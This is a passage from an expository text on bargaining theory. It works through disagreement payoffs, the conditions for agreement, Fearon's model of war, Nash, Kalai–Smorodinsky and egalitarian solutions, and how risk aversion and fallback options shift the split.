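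### The shares depend on what goes into the total

Even when everything is measured in money, an analyst can correctly choose V in more than one way, as the house sale showed. Suppose a car is worth 5,000 to its owner and 8,000 to a buyer. The analyst could count the value of the car, only the value the sale adds, or the value of the car plus the 10,000 that the buyer has in the bank.

| What the analyst counts | V | (d1, d2) | (q1, q2) | G | Acceptable prices |
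|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car | 8,000 | (5,000, 0) | (0.625, 0) | 3,000 | 5,000 to 8,000 |
| Only the gains | 3,000 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 3,000 | 5,000 to 8,000 |
| The car and the buyer's savings | 18,000 | (5,000, 10,000) | (0.28, 0.56) | 3,000 | 5,000 to 8,000 |

The prices are the same in every row because anything the analyst adds to a disagreement payoff also goes into the total, so it cancels out of G but not out of q. As a result, the owner's normalised disagreement payoff can be 0.625, 0.28 or 0, and the buyer's can be higher or lower than the owner's, for the same sale.

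If a seller could get 62 per cent without a deal, we need to know what total that percentage is taken from before we can judge the seller's strength. An analyst can compare normalised payoffs between two negotiations only if both totals count the same things. Kryskowski and Kryskowski therefore always use operating income as the total.

Mixing the rows produces wrong prices. Someone who took 0.625 from the first row and the total of 3,000 from the second would conclude that the owner must gain at least 1,875 from the sale. They would then rule out every price below 6,875, even though the owner would accept 5,000.

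### The condition for an agreement

With transferable payoffs, an individually rational agreement exists exactly when

d1 + d2 ≤ V.

The proof has to run in both directions.

1. Suppose such an agreement exists, and that it pays the parties x1 and x2. Each gets at least its disagreement payoff, so x1 ≥ d1 and x2 ≥ d2. Adding these gives x1 + x2 ≥ d1 + d2. No agreement can pay out more than the total, so x1 + x2 ≤ V. It follows that d1 + d2 ≤ V.
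2. Now suppose that d1 + d2 ≤ V. Pay party 1 exactly d1 and party 2 the rest, V − d1. These payments add up to V, so the parties can make them. Party 1 gets its disagreement payoff, and party 2 gets at least d2, because V − d1 ≥ d2. An individually rational agreement therefore exists.

If V is positive, dividing both sides of the condition by V gives q1 + q2 ≤ 1. Kryskowski and Kryskowski state the condition in this form, reasoning that a sum above 1 would leave too little profit to cover what each side gives up by signing.

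Step 1 uses only the fact that no agreement pays out more than V. Step 2 also assumes that the parties can divide V however they like. Disagreement payoffs that add up to more than V therefore always rule out a deal, but a smaller sum guarantees one only if the parties can make the payment in step 2.

On the normalised scale, party 1's share can be anything from q1 to 1 − q2. The width of the range is

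1 − q1 − q2 = G/V.

For the two firms, the width of the range is 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, so half of the total is open to bargaining. A rise of 0.1 in q1 cuts 0.1 off the bottom of party 1's range, and a rise of 0.1 in q2 cuts 0.1 off the top. The bargaining weight, not the width, determines where in the range the parties settle. Even when the range is wide, they may fail to agree because one party misjudges the other's disagreement payoff and asks for too much.

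In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon applied this arithmetic to states that can either divide something or fight over it. Suppose the disputed territory is worth 1 and the winner of a war takes all of it. State A would win with probability p, and the war would cost the two states cA and cB. The disagreement payoffs are then p − cA for A and 1 − p − cB for B. Their sum is 1 − cA − cB, because p cancels out. As long as war costs anything, the sum is below 1 and some division is better than war for both states. A's share can be anything from p − cA to p + cB, a range as wide as the joint cost of fighting.

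In Fearon's illustration, two people are dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs them $20 each and gives each an even chance of winning all the money. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, so both will accept any split that gives each person between $30 and $70. If one person were stronger, this range would shift but its width would stay the same.

The result contradicts a common explanation of war, that states fight when each expects to gain more from war than it costs. Both people in the illustration expect a profit of $30 from fighting, but still have $40 to gain by avoiding it. The same holds whenever failing to agree means dividing the same total at a cost, as in most lawsuits over a sum of money. If talks fail in such a case, it isn't for lack of an acceptable deal. The main causes Fearon proposes are private information and states' inability to commit to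 a bargain.

### When there is nothing to gain

Suppose the two firms could earn only 100 together, but still 60 and 40 separately. Their disagreement payoffs then add up to the total, a case Nash's theory excludes. The only individually rational division is (60, 40), which gives each firm what it would get without a deal. They might sign it, but they have no reason to, and a lawyer's fee of 1 would be enough to stop them.

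Kryskowski and Kryskowski note that a party with a normalised disagreement payoff of 1 is indifferent between dealing and not dealing. This is true in their model because neither payoff can be negative. If q1 is 1, q2 has to be 0, and party 1 must receive the entire total. If q2 could be −0.1, party 1 might get up to 1.1, so it could gain from a deal.

When q1 and q2 are estimates, a sum close to 1 doesn't settle whether a deal is possible. If each could be wrong by 0.05, a sum of 0.95 is weak evidence that a deal is possible, and a sum of 1.05 is weak evidence that it isn't.

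If the firms could earn only 90 together, no division would work. Paying party 1 its 60 leaves 30 for party 2, which can get 40 without a deal. A better mediator could not close the gap, and neither could a side payment, because whatever one firm receives, the other loses. Together the firms get 100 without a deal and 90 with one, so parting is the efficient outcome for the two of them. A deal would become possible only if the total rose or one of the alternatives got worse.

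The check also has to cover outside options, even when they play no part in the disagreement point. Suppose that the firms earn 60 and 40 while talks continue, and that they could get 120 and 90 from other partners after leaving for good. The disagreement payoffs add up to 100, which is below the total of 200. But the outside options add up to 210, so at least one firm would do better to leave, whatever the proposed division. The analyst should repeat the sum using each party's outside option wherever it is higher than its disagreement payoff. The formula for the split still uses the original disagreement payoffs.

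### Negative payoffs and negative totals

A party's disagreement payoff is negative when it would end up below the level the analyst has chosen as zero if the parties failed to agree. Suppose party 1 has no other work and would owe a customer a penalty of 20 if the talks failed. The disagreement point is then (−20, 40), and the normalised payoffs are −0.1 and 0.2. The gain from agreement is 200 + 20 − 40 = 180.

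Party 1's range now starts at −20. Party 1 could sensibly sign a deal that loses it 10, because no deal would lose it 20. Party 2's range goes up to 220, which is more than the total, because party 1 might pay it up to 20 on top of the total. The width is still 1 − q1 − q2, which is 0.9 here, and it would exceed 1 if both disagreement payoffs were negative.

Kryskowski and Kryskowski restrict each normalised payoff to between 0 and 1. This range suits a licensee who can drop the product at no cost, but not one who has already promised it to customers.

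When a party's disagreement payoff is negative, the range of possible agreements also depends on what that party can give the other. In Fearon's model, suppose A has a 10 per cent chance of winning and war costs each side 0.2. War is then worth −0.1 to A, and the formula gives A a range from −0.1 to 0.3. A can't hold less than zero territory, so the part of the range below zero is possible only if A can also give B something else, such as money.

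When the total is negative, the test based on shares gives the wrong answer. *Nash-Peering* (Zarchy, Dovrolis and colleagues, 2016) studies pairs of internet networks that exchange traffic through an intermediary but could link directly. It counts the costs of carrying the traffic but not its value to users, so the payoffs are usually negative.

Suppose the traffic costs the two networks 10 and 6 without a link, and 3 each with one. Their total payoff with a link is −6, and the disagreement point is (−10, −6). Since −16 is less than −6, an agreement is possible, and it saves the networks 10. But dividing the disagreement payoffs by −6 gives 1.67 and 1, which add up to 2.67. Because this is more than 1, an agreement wrongly appears impossible. This happens because dividing an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Zarchy and colleagues avoid the error by subtracting the networks' joint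 costs with the link from their joint costs without it, 16 − 6 = 10, and recommending a link whenever the difference is positive.

### Figures that do not belong together

Most mistakes in the test come from adding or comparing figures that describe different things. The simplest is mixing time periods. If the total of 200 is a year's income and party 1 could earn 5 a month elsewhere, its disagreement payoff is 60 and q1 is 0.3. Entering 5 would make q1 0.025.

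The dates of payments matter even when the payoffs cover the same period. Suppose a joint project would pay 110 a year from now, while the firms could get 60 and 45 today by selling their equipment. The disagreement payoffs add up to 105, so the project appears to be worth 5 more than selling. But if both firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year, 110 next year is worth 100 today, and they should sell. If they discount at different rates, the value of the project depends on which firm receives the later payments. The analyst then has to find the most valuable arrangement of payments and use its value as the total.

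Costs are easy to count twice. Zarchy and colleagues describe two people, Alice and Bob, who could find a treasure together but would have to spend all their savings to reach it. Say the treasure is worth 100 and their savings are 30 and 20. Without a deal they keep their savings, so the total is 100, the disagreement point is (30, 20), and the gain from agreement is 50. Subtracting the savings from the treasure first gives a total of 50 and a disagreement point of (0, 0), with the same gain. But an analyst who subtracts the savings from the treasure and also enters them as disagreement payoffs will get 50 − 30 − 20 = 0 and wrongly conclude that Alice and Bob gain nothing by agreeing.

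Money that a party has already spent and can't recover, with or without a deal, should be deducted from both the total and that party's disagreement payoff, or from neither. If party 1 has spent 30 on research, deducting it only from the total of 200 would shrink the gain from agreement to 70. Deducting it from both leaves the gain at 100.

Probabilities have to be consistent too. Suppose that in the fight over $100, one person expects to win with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.7. After subtracting the $20 that fighting costs each of them, they value the fight at $60 and $50, a total of $110. But their chances of winning can't add up to 150 per cent. If both payoffs are calculated from the same probability, they add up to $60, whatever that probability is. An analyst should therefore use one estimate for both sides when checking whether a mutually beneficial deal exists,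 though two overconfident people may still fail to reach it.

The total should be the most the parties could jointly get, and an existing proposal may fall short of it. Zarchy and colleagues warn network operators against averaging costs over several routes. Say a direct link would save 10 on one route and lose 4 on another. A contract for both routes would gain 6, so the networks would sign it, although a contract for the first route alone would gain 10. If the second route would lose 12 instead, the joint contract would lose 2, so the networks would reject it and miss the gain of 10 from the first route.

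### When one party cannot compensate the other

The sum test guarantees an agreement only when a payoff can pass from one party to the other. Kıbrıs's tariff negotiation provides a case in which it can't. The European Union wants the candidate country to charge a low tariff t, and the country wants a high one, with t between 0 and 1. In one version, the Union's payoff from an agreement is 1 − t and the country's is √t, because the country is averse to risk. Call the country's payoff x1 and the Union's x2. The best available pairs then lie on the curve

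x2 = 1 − x1².

The joint total, x1 + 1 − x1², reaches its maximum of 1.25 when x1 is 0.5 and x2 is 0.75, which means a tariff of 0.25.

Kıbrıs sets both disagreement payoffs at zero. Suppose instead that they are 0.9 for the country and 0.3 for the Union. They add up to 1.2, which is less than the maximum total of 1.25, but no agreement is possible. If the country gets 0.9, the most the Union can get is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The country needs a tariff of at least 0.81, and the Union will accept no more than 0.7. Drawing lots between two tariffs would not help, because the curve of possible payoffs bulges outwards, so any mixture of two points on it lies inside it.

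If payoffs were transferable, the same figures would allow a deal. The parties would set the tariff at 0.25 and the Union would give 0.4 to the country, leaving the country with 0.9 and the Union with 0.35. Without that payment, they can reach a total of 1.25 only if the country accepts 0.5 and the Union accepts 0.75.

In such cases, the analyst can give party 1 exactly its disagreement payoff, find the most that party 2 could then get, and compare this with d2. Here party 2 could get at most 0.19, which is less than its d2 of 0.3. This method works with or without transfers and does not depend on the units.

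The sum test does depend on the units. If we double the country's payoffs, the largest joint total becomes 2 and the disagreement payoffs add up to 1.8 + 0.3 = 2.1, so the test now correctly rules out a deal. For a feasible set that bulges outwards, like this one, if no agreement is possible, some choice of units will always show this, but an analyst who tries only one set of units may miss it.

Economists have argued over how this limit applies to divorce. According to the Becker–Coase theorem, changes in divorce law should not affect how many couples divorce. A law that makes divorce better for one spouse and worse for the other by the same amount leaves the sum of their disagreement payoffs unchanged. If the marriage was worth more than that sum before, it still is, and the spouse who would now do better in a divorce can get a larger share within the marriage.

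In *The Becker-Coase Theorem Reconsidered*, Chiappori, Iyigun and Weiss (2015) examine couples who share public goods, which both can enjoy at once, such as a well-kept home. They find that for these couples, the Becker-Coase theorem holds only if payoffs are transferable both during marriage and after divorce, and if people would trade shared consumption for private consumption at the same rate whether married or divorced. Both requirements are strong, since a divorced couple no longer shares a home.

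The tariff curve shows how the theorem can fail. Suppose it describes the payoffs two spouses can get by staying married. If divorce would give them 0.3 and 0.9, they can stay married, because the first spouse can have 0.3 while the second has up to 0.91. If a new law swaps the divorce payoffs to 0.9 and 0.3, they divorce, even though those payoffs still sum to 1.2.

Transfers can also fail because the buyer lacks cash. Mohan values Aruna's house at £70,000, but if he can raise only £45,000, he cannot pay the £50,000 she needs, and they lose the £20,000 gain from agreement. A loan or an agreement to pay in instalments would solve this problem.

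### Things that will not divide

If a prize can't be divided, one side may refuse a deal even when the disagreement payoffs add up to less than the total. Suppose two people want an heirloom worth 100 to each, and disagreement is worth 30 to each. Their disagreement payoffs add up to only 60, but if one takes the heirloom and pays nothing, the other gets 0 and would refuse. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes could explain wars, because states can pay each other, as the United States did for Louisiana and Alaska, or link one dispute to another. If neither works, they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

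Fearon also concedes that such devices are often unavailable in practice. The immediate issue in the Franco-Prussian War was which prince would take the Spanish throne, and alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to be workable. An analyst who relies on the sum test for an indivisible prize should therefore be able to name the device that would divide it and explain why both sides would accept it.

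Attitudes to risk matter when disagreement is itself a gamble. Suppose the two people with $100 could fight over it at no cost, with even chances of winning. Their average payoffs of $50 each add up to the full $100, so they would have nothing to gain from a deal if they were indifferent to risk. But if each person's utility is the square root of the money, an even chance of $100 is worth the same as $25 for sure. Any division that gives each of them more than $25 is then better for both than fighting, so either person's share can range from $25 to $75. Fearon points out more generally that people who dislike risk have a reason to settle even when conflict is free.

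People who enjoy risk are in the opposite position. If utility is the square of the money, an even chance of $100 is worth about $71 for certain. Two such people would need more than $140 between them to give up the fight, and no division of $100 can provide that. They could still agree to toss a coin for the money, which offers the same gamble and avoids any cost of fighting, provided the loser would accept the result. The practical rule is to replace each uncertain disagreement payoff with the certain sum the party would accept instead, and then add those sums.

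### Three or more parties

When there are more than two parties, some of them may leave together, so checking what each would get alone is not enough. Suppose three firms can earn 1 by cooperating, any two can earn 0.8 without the third, and a single firm can earn nothing. The individual disagreement payoffs add to zero, so every division of the total is individually rational, but none gives every pair at least the 0.8 it could earn without the third firm.

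To see why, let the firms' payoffs be x1, x2 and x3. No pair will want to leave only if

- x1 + x2 ≥ 0.8
- x1 + x3 ≥ 0.8
- x2 + x3 ≥ 0.8.

Each payoff appears twice on the left, so adding the three conditions gives 2(x1 + x2 + x3) ≥ 2.4. The firms would have to receive at least 1.2 in total, but there is only 1 to divide. An equal division gives each pair 0.67, and any pair could leave and share 0.8. But if firms 1 and 2 left with 0.4 each, firm 3 could offer firm 2 a payoff of 0.5 and keep 0.3. Firm 1, now with nothing, could then offer firm 3 a payoff of 0.4, and such offers could continue indefinitely.

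The *core* is the set of divisions that no group of parties could improve on by acting alone. Here it is empty, but it would include the equal division if no pair could earn more than two-thirds of the total.

If two parties with transferable payoffs fail the test, they do better apart. The three firms fail it even though they do better together, earning 1 as a group and at most 0.8 if one of them is left out, because no division of the 1 would survive every side deal. A rule that no firm may act without the consent of the other two would prevent side deals, and any division that gave each firm something would then be better for all three than no agreement.

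The conditions on pairs can also narrow a range without emptying it. In Abreu and Manea's example, a seller has a good worth 10 to one buyer and 6 to another. With only the first buyer, any price from 0 to 10 is individually rational. With both buyers, a price of 5 fails because it leaves the seller with 5 and the second buyer with nothing, when the two could share 6. Only prices from 6 to 10 satisfy every pair.

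## Calculating the split and seeing how it moves

The two firms have a total of 200 to split and a disagreement point of (60, 40), so both would accept any deal that pays party 1 between 60 and 160. Nash's four conditions, or axioms, single out one deal in that range.

### Nash's axioms and proof

The four axioms are efficiency (no other agreement is better for both parties), symmetry (the parties get equal payoffs if swapping them would change nothing), scale invariance (the zero and unit of each utility scale don't matter) and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, states efficiency a little more strictly than Nash, ruling out any agreement that could be improved for one party without making the other worse off. Nash also assumes that the feasible set is *convex*, which means it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set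 is convex if the parties can agree to draw lots between two deals.

Nash's own paper has no separate axiom for scale invariance, because he treats scales that differ only in their zero and unit as descriptions of the same preferences. He defends the independence axiom by imagining that the two people have found a fair bargain. They should then be willing to promise each other not to pursue certain other bargains. The promise shrinks the set of possible bargains but gives them no reason to change their choice.

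The proof starts from any solution that satisfies the axioms and shows that it must be the agreement with the largest product of gains.

1. Find that agreement, and rescale the payoffs so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement is (1, 1). Scale invariance allows this. The largest possible product is now 1.
2. No feasible pair of payoffs can add up to more than 2. Suppose (3, 0) were feasible. The parties could then draw lots with a 10 per cent chance of (3, 0) and a 90 per cent chance of (1, 1), which is worth (1.2, 0.9). The product is 1.08, but the largest product was supposed to be 1. The same argument rules out any other pair that adds up to more than 2, if we make the chance of getting it small enough.
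3. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetrical set whose edge is the line x1 + x2 = 2. Nash uses a square with one side on that line, and Demuynck uses a triangle. In the larger set, efficiency and symmetry leave (1, 1) as the only possible solution.
4. Now remove everything that was not in the original feasible set. Since (1, 1) is still there, the independence axiom makes it the solution of the original problem. Reversing the rescaling turns it back into the agreement from step 1.

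We still have to check that maximising the product satisfies the axioms, which is easier. For instance, the agreement with the largest product still has the largest product after we remove other agreements.

Kıbrıs notes that without symmetry, the remaining axioms allow a family of solutions that maximise a weighted product, (x1 − d1)^α × (x2 − d2)^(1−α). The axioms don't determine α, so an analyst has to estimate it from other evidence.

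### The formula for transferable payoffs

When payoffs are transferable, the parties only have to divide the gain from agreement, G. If party 1 gains g, party 2 gains G − g. The product of their gains is

g(G − g) = G²/4 − (g − G/2)²,

which is largest when g is half of G. With unequal weights, we can maximise the logarithm of the weighted product, α ln g + (1 − α) ln(G − g). Setting its derivative to zero gives α/g = (1 − α)/(G − g), so g = αG. Each party therefore gets its disagreement payoff plus its share of the gain:

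x1 = d1 + α(V − d1 − d2)

x2 = d2 + (1 − α)(V − d1 − d2).

With equal weights, these simplify to

x1 = (V + d1 − d2)/2 and x2 = (V + d2 − d1)/2.

For the two firms, x1 is (200 + 60 − 40)/2 = 110 and x2 is 90. Each gains 50, and the product of the gains is 2,500. If they settled on 120 and 80 instead, the gains would be 60 and 40, and the product would be 2,400.

Subtracting one equal-weight formula from the other gives x1 − x2 = d1 − d2. The firms' payoffs from the deal differ by 20 because their disagreement payoffs do. Disagreement points of (20, 0) and (90, 70) would also lead to 110 and 90. With equal weights, then, the difference between the disagreement payoffs determines who gets more and by how much. Their sum determines whether a deal is possible. The gap does not grow with the total. If V were 2,000, the firms would get 1,010 and 990.

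The formula produces an answer even when no deal is possible. For a disagreement point of (120, 100), it gives 110 and 90, which both firms would refuse. The analyst therefore has to compare the sum of the disagreement payoffs with the total before using the formula.

With unequal weights, the gap between the payoffs is d1 − d2 + (2α − 1)G. The sum of the disagreement payoffs then affects who gets more, because it determines G. If α is 0.3 and the disagreement point is (60, 40), party 1 gets 90 and party 2 gets 110. At (90, 70), where the difference is also 20, party 1 gets 102 and party 2 gets 98.

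### How far each disagreement payoff moves the split

Collecting the terms in the formula for x1 gives

x1 = αV + (1 − α)d1 − αd2.

Party 1's payoff therefore rises by 1 − α when its own disagreement payoff, d1, rises by one, and falls by α when party 2's disagreement payoff, d2, rises by one. When d1 rises, party 1 gets the extra unit before any bargaining, but the gain from agreement shrinks by one, so party 1 loses the α it would have received from that unit. When d2 rises, the gain also shrinks by one, and party 1 loses α without getting anything back.

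| Disagreement point (V = 200) | Gain from agreement | Split with α = 0.5 | Split with α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 200 | 100 and 100 | 160 and 40 |
| (60, 40) | 100 | 110 and 90 | 140 and 60 |
| (80, 40) | 80 | 120 and 80 | 144 and 56 |
| (60, 60) | 80 | 100 and 100 | 124 and 76 |
| (−20, 40) | 180 | 70 and 130 | 124 and 76 |
| (90, 70) | 40 | 110 and 90 | 122 and 78 |
| (110, 90) | 0 | 110 and 90 | 110 and 90 |
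| (160, 40) | 0 | 160 and 40 | 160 and 40 |
| (120, 100) | −20 | No deal | No deal |

With equal weights, party 1 gains as much from adding 20 to its own disagreement payoff as from taking 20 off party 2's. If party 1's weight is 0.8, raising its own disagreement payoff from 60 to 80 gets it only 4 more, while raising party 2's from 40 to 60 leaves it with 16 less. A party with a high bargaining weight already gets most of the gain from agreement, so its payoff depends more on the other side's alternative than on its own. The reverse is true for a party with a low weight. Real bargainers may not respond this strongly.

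The weight α matters less as the disagreement payoffs take up more of the total. Changing α from 0.5 to 0.8 moves 60 from party 2 to party 1 when the disagreement point is (0, 0), but only 12 when it is (90, 70). When the disagreement payoffs add up to the whole total, as at (110, 90) and (160, 40), the weight makes no difference. An analyst who is unsure of α should first find out how large G is. If G is small, estimating the disagreement payoffs precisely will help more than arguing about bargaining strength.

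### When payoffs are not transferable

In Kıbrıs's tariff negotiation, party 1 is the candidate country, which dislikes risk, and party 2 is the European Union. The tariff is x1², and the best available payoffs lie on the curve x2 = 1 − x1². The two sides cannot compensate each other, so the formula for transferable payoffs does not apply and we have to maximise the product directly.

With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the product is x1(1 − x1²). Its derivative, 1 − 3x1², is zero when x1 is 1/√3, so the Nash solution is about (0.577, 0.667), a tariff of one-third. If the country would instead get 0.5 without a deal, the product is (x1 − 0.5)(1 − x1²), and setting its derivative to zero gives 3x1² − x1 − 1 = 0. The Nash solution is then about (0.768, 0.411), a tariff of 0.59.

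The country's disagreement payoff rose by 0.5 and its payoff from the deal rose by 0.19, well short of the half-for-one response that equal weights give with transferable payoffs. The Union lost 0.256, more than the country gained. The response also varies along the curve. For any disagreement point that leaves room for a deal, the same method gives

x1 = (d1 + √(d1² + 3(1 − d2)))/3.

When the disagreement point is near (0, 0), a small increase in d1 raises x1 by about a third of that increase. Near (0.5, 0), it raises x1 by about 43 per cent of the increase. An analyst working with a curved frontier therefore has to recalculate the sensitivity for each disagreement point.

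We can check the answer using the slope of the curve. At any point, a small increase in the country's payoff lowers the Union's payoff by 2x1 times as much. At the Nash solution, the Union's gain divided by the country's gain equals this rate of exchange. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the gains are 0.667 and 0.577, and both their ratio and 2x1 are 1.155. John Harsanyi proved a general version of this result in 1959. According to *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (de Clippel, 2004), it means that we can rescale the payoffs so that the Nash solution gives both parties equal gains and also maximises their total. Transferable payoffs already have a rate of exchange of one, so the gains are equal without rescaling.

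### Two rival solutions

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. It gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could get from any deal the other would accept. If a1 and a2 are the parties' best possible payoffs, the solution is the efficient agreement at which

(x1 − d1)/(a1 − d1) = (x2 − d2)/(a2 − d2).

On the tariff curve with a disagreement point of (0, 0), each side could get at most 1, so the solution gives them equal payoffs. Solving x = 1 − x² gives 0.618 each. If the disagreement point moves to (0.5, 0), the country could still get at most 1, which is now a gain of 0.5. The Union could get at most 0.75, because it has to leave the country with 0.5. The solution is then about (0.771, 0.406), which gives each side 54 per cent of its largest possible gain.

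Kalai's *egalitarian solution*, from 1977, gives both parties the same gain over their disagreement payoffs and makes that gain as large as possible.

| Solution | From (0, 0) | From (0.5, 0) | Increase for the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.577 and 0.667 | 0.768 and 0.411 | 0.190 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 and 0.618 | 0.771 and 0.406 | 0.153 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 and 0.618 | 0.823 and 0.323 | 0.205 |

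When payoffs are transferable and the weights are equal, all three solutions give the same split. The most either party can gain is G, because the other will accept anything down to its disagreement payoff. Giving each party the same fraction of its maximum gain therefore gives them equal gains, and equal gains also maximize Nash's product. Nash's first three axioms are enough to produce this split. Subtracting the disagreement payoffs leaves a symmetrical problem, and symmetry and efficiency then divide G in half. Someone dividing money between two risk-neutral parties can therefore usually ignore the dispute over the independence axiom.

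A limit on what one party may receive brings back the dispute over whether losing deals that nobody would have chosen should weaken that party. Suppose the total is 200, the disagreement point is (60, 40), and a regulator bars any deal that pays party 1 more than 120. Nash's solution is still 110 and 90, because the forbidden deals do not affect it. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, party 1's largest possible gain falls from 100 to 60, and the split becomes 97.5 and 102.5. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa argued in 1957 that removing options can be biased against one side, and that this bias should affect the outcome. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022) records that Nash had expressed some misgivings in 1953 about his axiom that removing unchosen deals should not change the outcome.

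Kalai and Smorodinsky replace the independence axiom with a monotonicity axiom. Under this axiom, neither party should end up with less if the feasible set grows and each party's best possible payoff stays the same. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) shows that Nash's solution can violate this, moving from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65) when the feasible set grows. This happens, for instance, if the original set has outer corners at (0, 1), (0.7, 0.7) and (1, 0), and the larger set adds a corner at (0.8, 0.65). Party 2 loses 0.05 although every earlier deal is still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays at (0.7, 0.7).

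The uniqueness proof for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts with a smaller set and expands it to the feasible set, whereas Nash's starts with a larger set and shrinks it. Demuynck rescales the problem so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and both best payoffs are 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is then some point (k, k). The shape with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1) is symmetrical, so any solution that satisfies efficiency and symmetry must select (k, k) from it. This shape lies inside the rescaled feasible set, provided that a party can always take less than it could have. By monotonicity, expanding the shape to the full set cannot reduce either payoff. No feasible point is better than (k, k) for one party without being worse for the other, so the solution remains (k, k).

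Stambaugh (2017) works out exactly when the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions coincide in *Coincidence of two solutions to Nash's bargaining problem*. When they differ, Nash's tends to respond more strongly to one party's advantage, according to *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026). The tariff curve is an example. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), each side could get at most 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them equal payoffs. Nash's solution favours the Union, because at equal payoffs the country can raise the Union's payoff by 1 per cent while lowering its own by less than 1 per cent.

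Nash's solution has better support than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as a prediction of ordinary negotiations. In the game of alternating offers, both sides' offers are close to the Nash solution when delays are short, and banning much more extreme deals would not change those offers. Hervé Moulin designed a game that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but few negotiations follow its rules. An arbitrator's choice between the two solutions depends on whether a party's best possible payoff gives it a claim to more.

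The egalitarian solution also assumes that a unit of payoff means the same for both sides. Suppose neither side is averse to risk, so the payoffs are t for the country and 1 − t for the Union. All three solutions then set the tariff at one-half. If we double the numbers on the Union's scale, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky tariffs stay at one-half, but the egalitarian tariff rises to two-thirds. In *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, Bossert (1994) defends comparing payoffs between sides by arguing that arbitrators do it all the time, for example when they judge one side's loss to be less serious than the other's.

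An arbitrator could also maximise the sum of the payoffs and ignore the disagreement point. On the tariff curve this always gives (0.5, 0.75), which the first country would refuse if its disagreement payoff were 0.6. But maximising a sum is consistent with the usual axioms for choosing between gambles. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can be the favourite outcome of a planner who follows those axioms. If such a planner ranked outcomes by Nash's product, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both score zero, yet a coin toss between them, worth 0.5 to each party, would score 0.25. The planner would then prefer the coin toss to either of its possible outcomes, which the axioms forbid.

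### How risk aversion changes a money split

When the country changes from being indifferent to risk to having a payoff of √t, the tariff falls from one-half to one-third in Nash's solution and to 0.38 in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Kıbrıs cites a general result by Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler that a party does better under either solution when its opponent is more averse to risk. A risk-averse party values an extra pound less once it has secured a reasonable amount, so it will give up more money to be sure of a deal.

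The effect of risk aversion depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose two parties are dividing 200, party 2 is indifferent to risk, and party 1's utility is the square root of the money it ends up with. If both would get nothing without a deal, Nash's solution maximises √x1 × (200 − x1), and party 1 gets about 67 instead of the 100 it would get if it were also indifferent to risk. With a disagreement point of (60, 40), the solution maximises (√x1 − √60)(160 − x1), and party 1 gets about 107 instead of 110. The reduction is smaller because the square root is much closer to a straight line between 60 and 160 than it is near zero. A good fallback therefore protects a cautious party by raising its starting point and leaving it with less at stake if talks fail.

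This gives a cautious party a reason to hide its caution. Kıbrıs works through a game in which the country and the Union each report their attitude to risk, and Nash's solution then sets the tariff. If the country reports a payoff of √t, the tariff is 0.33 or 0.5, depending on the Union's report. If it reports t, the tariff is 0.5 or 0.66. The country therefore does better to act as though it did not mind risk, whatever the Union does. The same is true of the Union, and when both do so, the tariff is 0.5. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that two parties dividing a single good this way end up with equal shares. Without good evidence about a party's attitude to risk, it is sensible to start by treating its payoff as money.

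### Moving the disagreement point while the deals stay the same

The independence and monotonicity axioms compare problems with different feasible sets. An analyst advising on one negotiation more often wants to know what happens when one side's fallback changes but the possible deals stay the same.

Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, tested the main solutions against the axiom that a party's payoff from the deal should not fall if its own disagreement payoff rises and nothing else changes. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all satisfy this axiom, but it does not guarantee that the payoff will rise. In the barter between Bill and Jack, Nash's solution lies at a corner of the feasible set. Bill has 12 without a trade and 24 with it. If a friend's promise raised the 12 to 14, the trade would stay the same. To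 give Bill more, the boys would have to let him keep the ball some of the time, and Jack would lose half a unit for each unit Bill gained. This change increases Nash's product only if Bill's disagreement payoff is above 14.

Thomson also considered a stronger axiom, that nobody else should gain when one party's disagreement payoff rises. With two parties and an efficient solution, this adds nothing to the weaker axiom, since one party can gain only if the other loses. With three parties, Nash's solution can violate it. Suppose a manufacturer needs parts from two suppliers, the three can earn 300 together, and the law requires the manufacturer to pay both suppliers the same amount. If any of them refuses, there is no deal. When all the disagreement payoffs are zero, maximising the product of the three gains gives each party 100. If the first supplier's disagreement payoff rises to 80, the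 solution gives each supplier 120 and the manufacturer 60. The second supplier gains 20 even though its own disagreement payoff is still zero.

Engwerda and Douven (2007) identify when small changes have no such side effects in *On the sensitivity matrix of the Nash bargaining solution*. They use a table showing how much each party's payoff responds to each disagreement payoff. For two parties with transferable payoffs, the row for party 1 is 1 − α and −α, and the row for party 2 is −(1 − α) and α. With freely transferable payoffs and equal weights, the side effect cannot occur among three parties either, because raising one party's disagreement payoff by one unit lowers each of the others' payoffs by a third of a unit.

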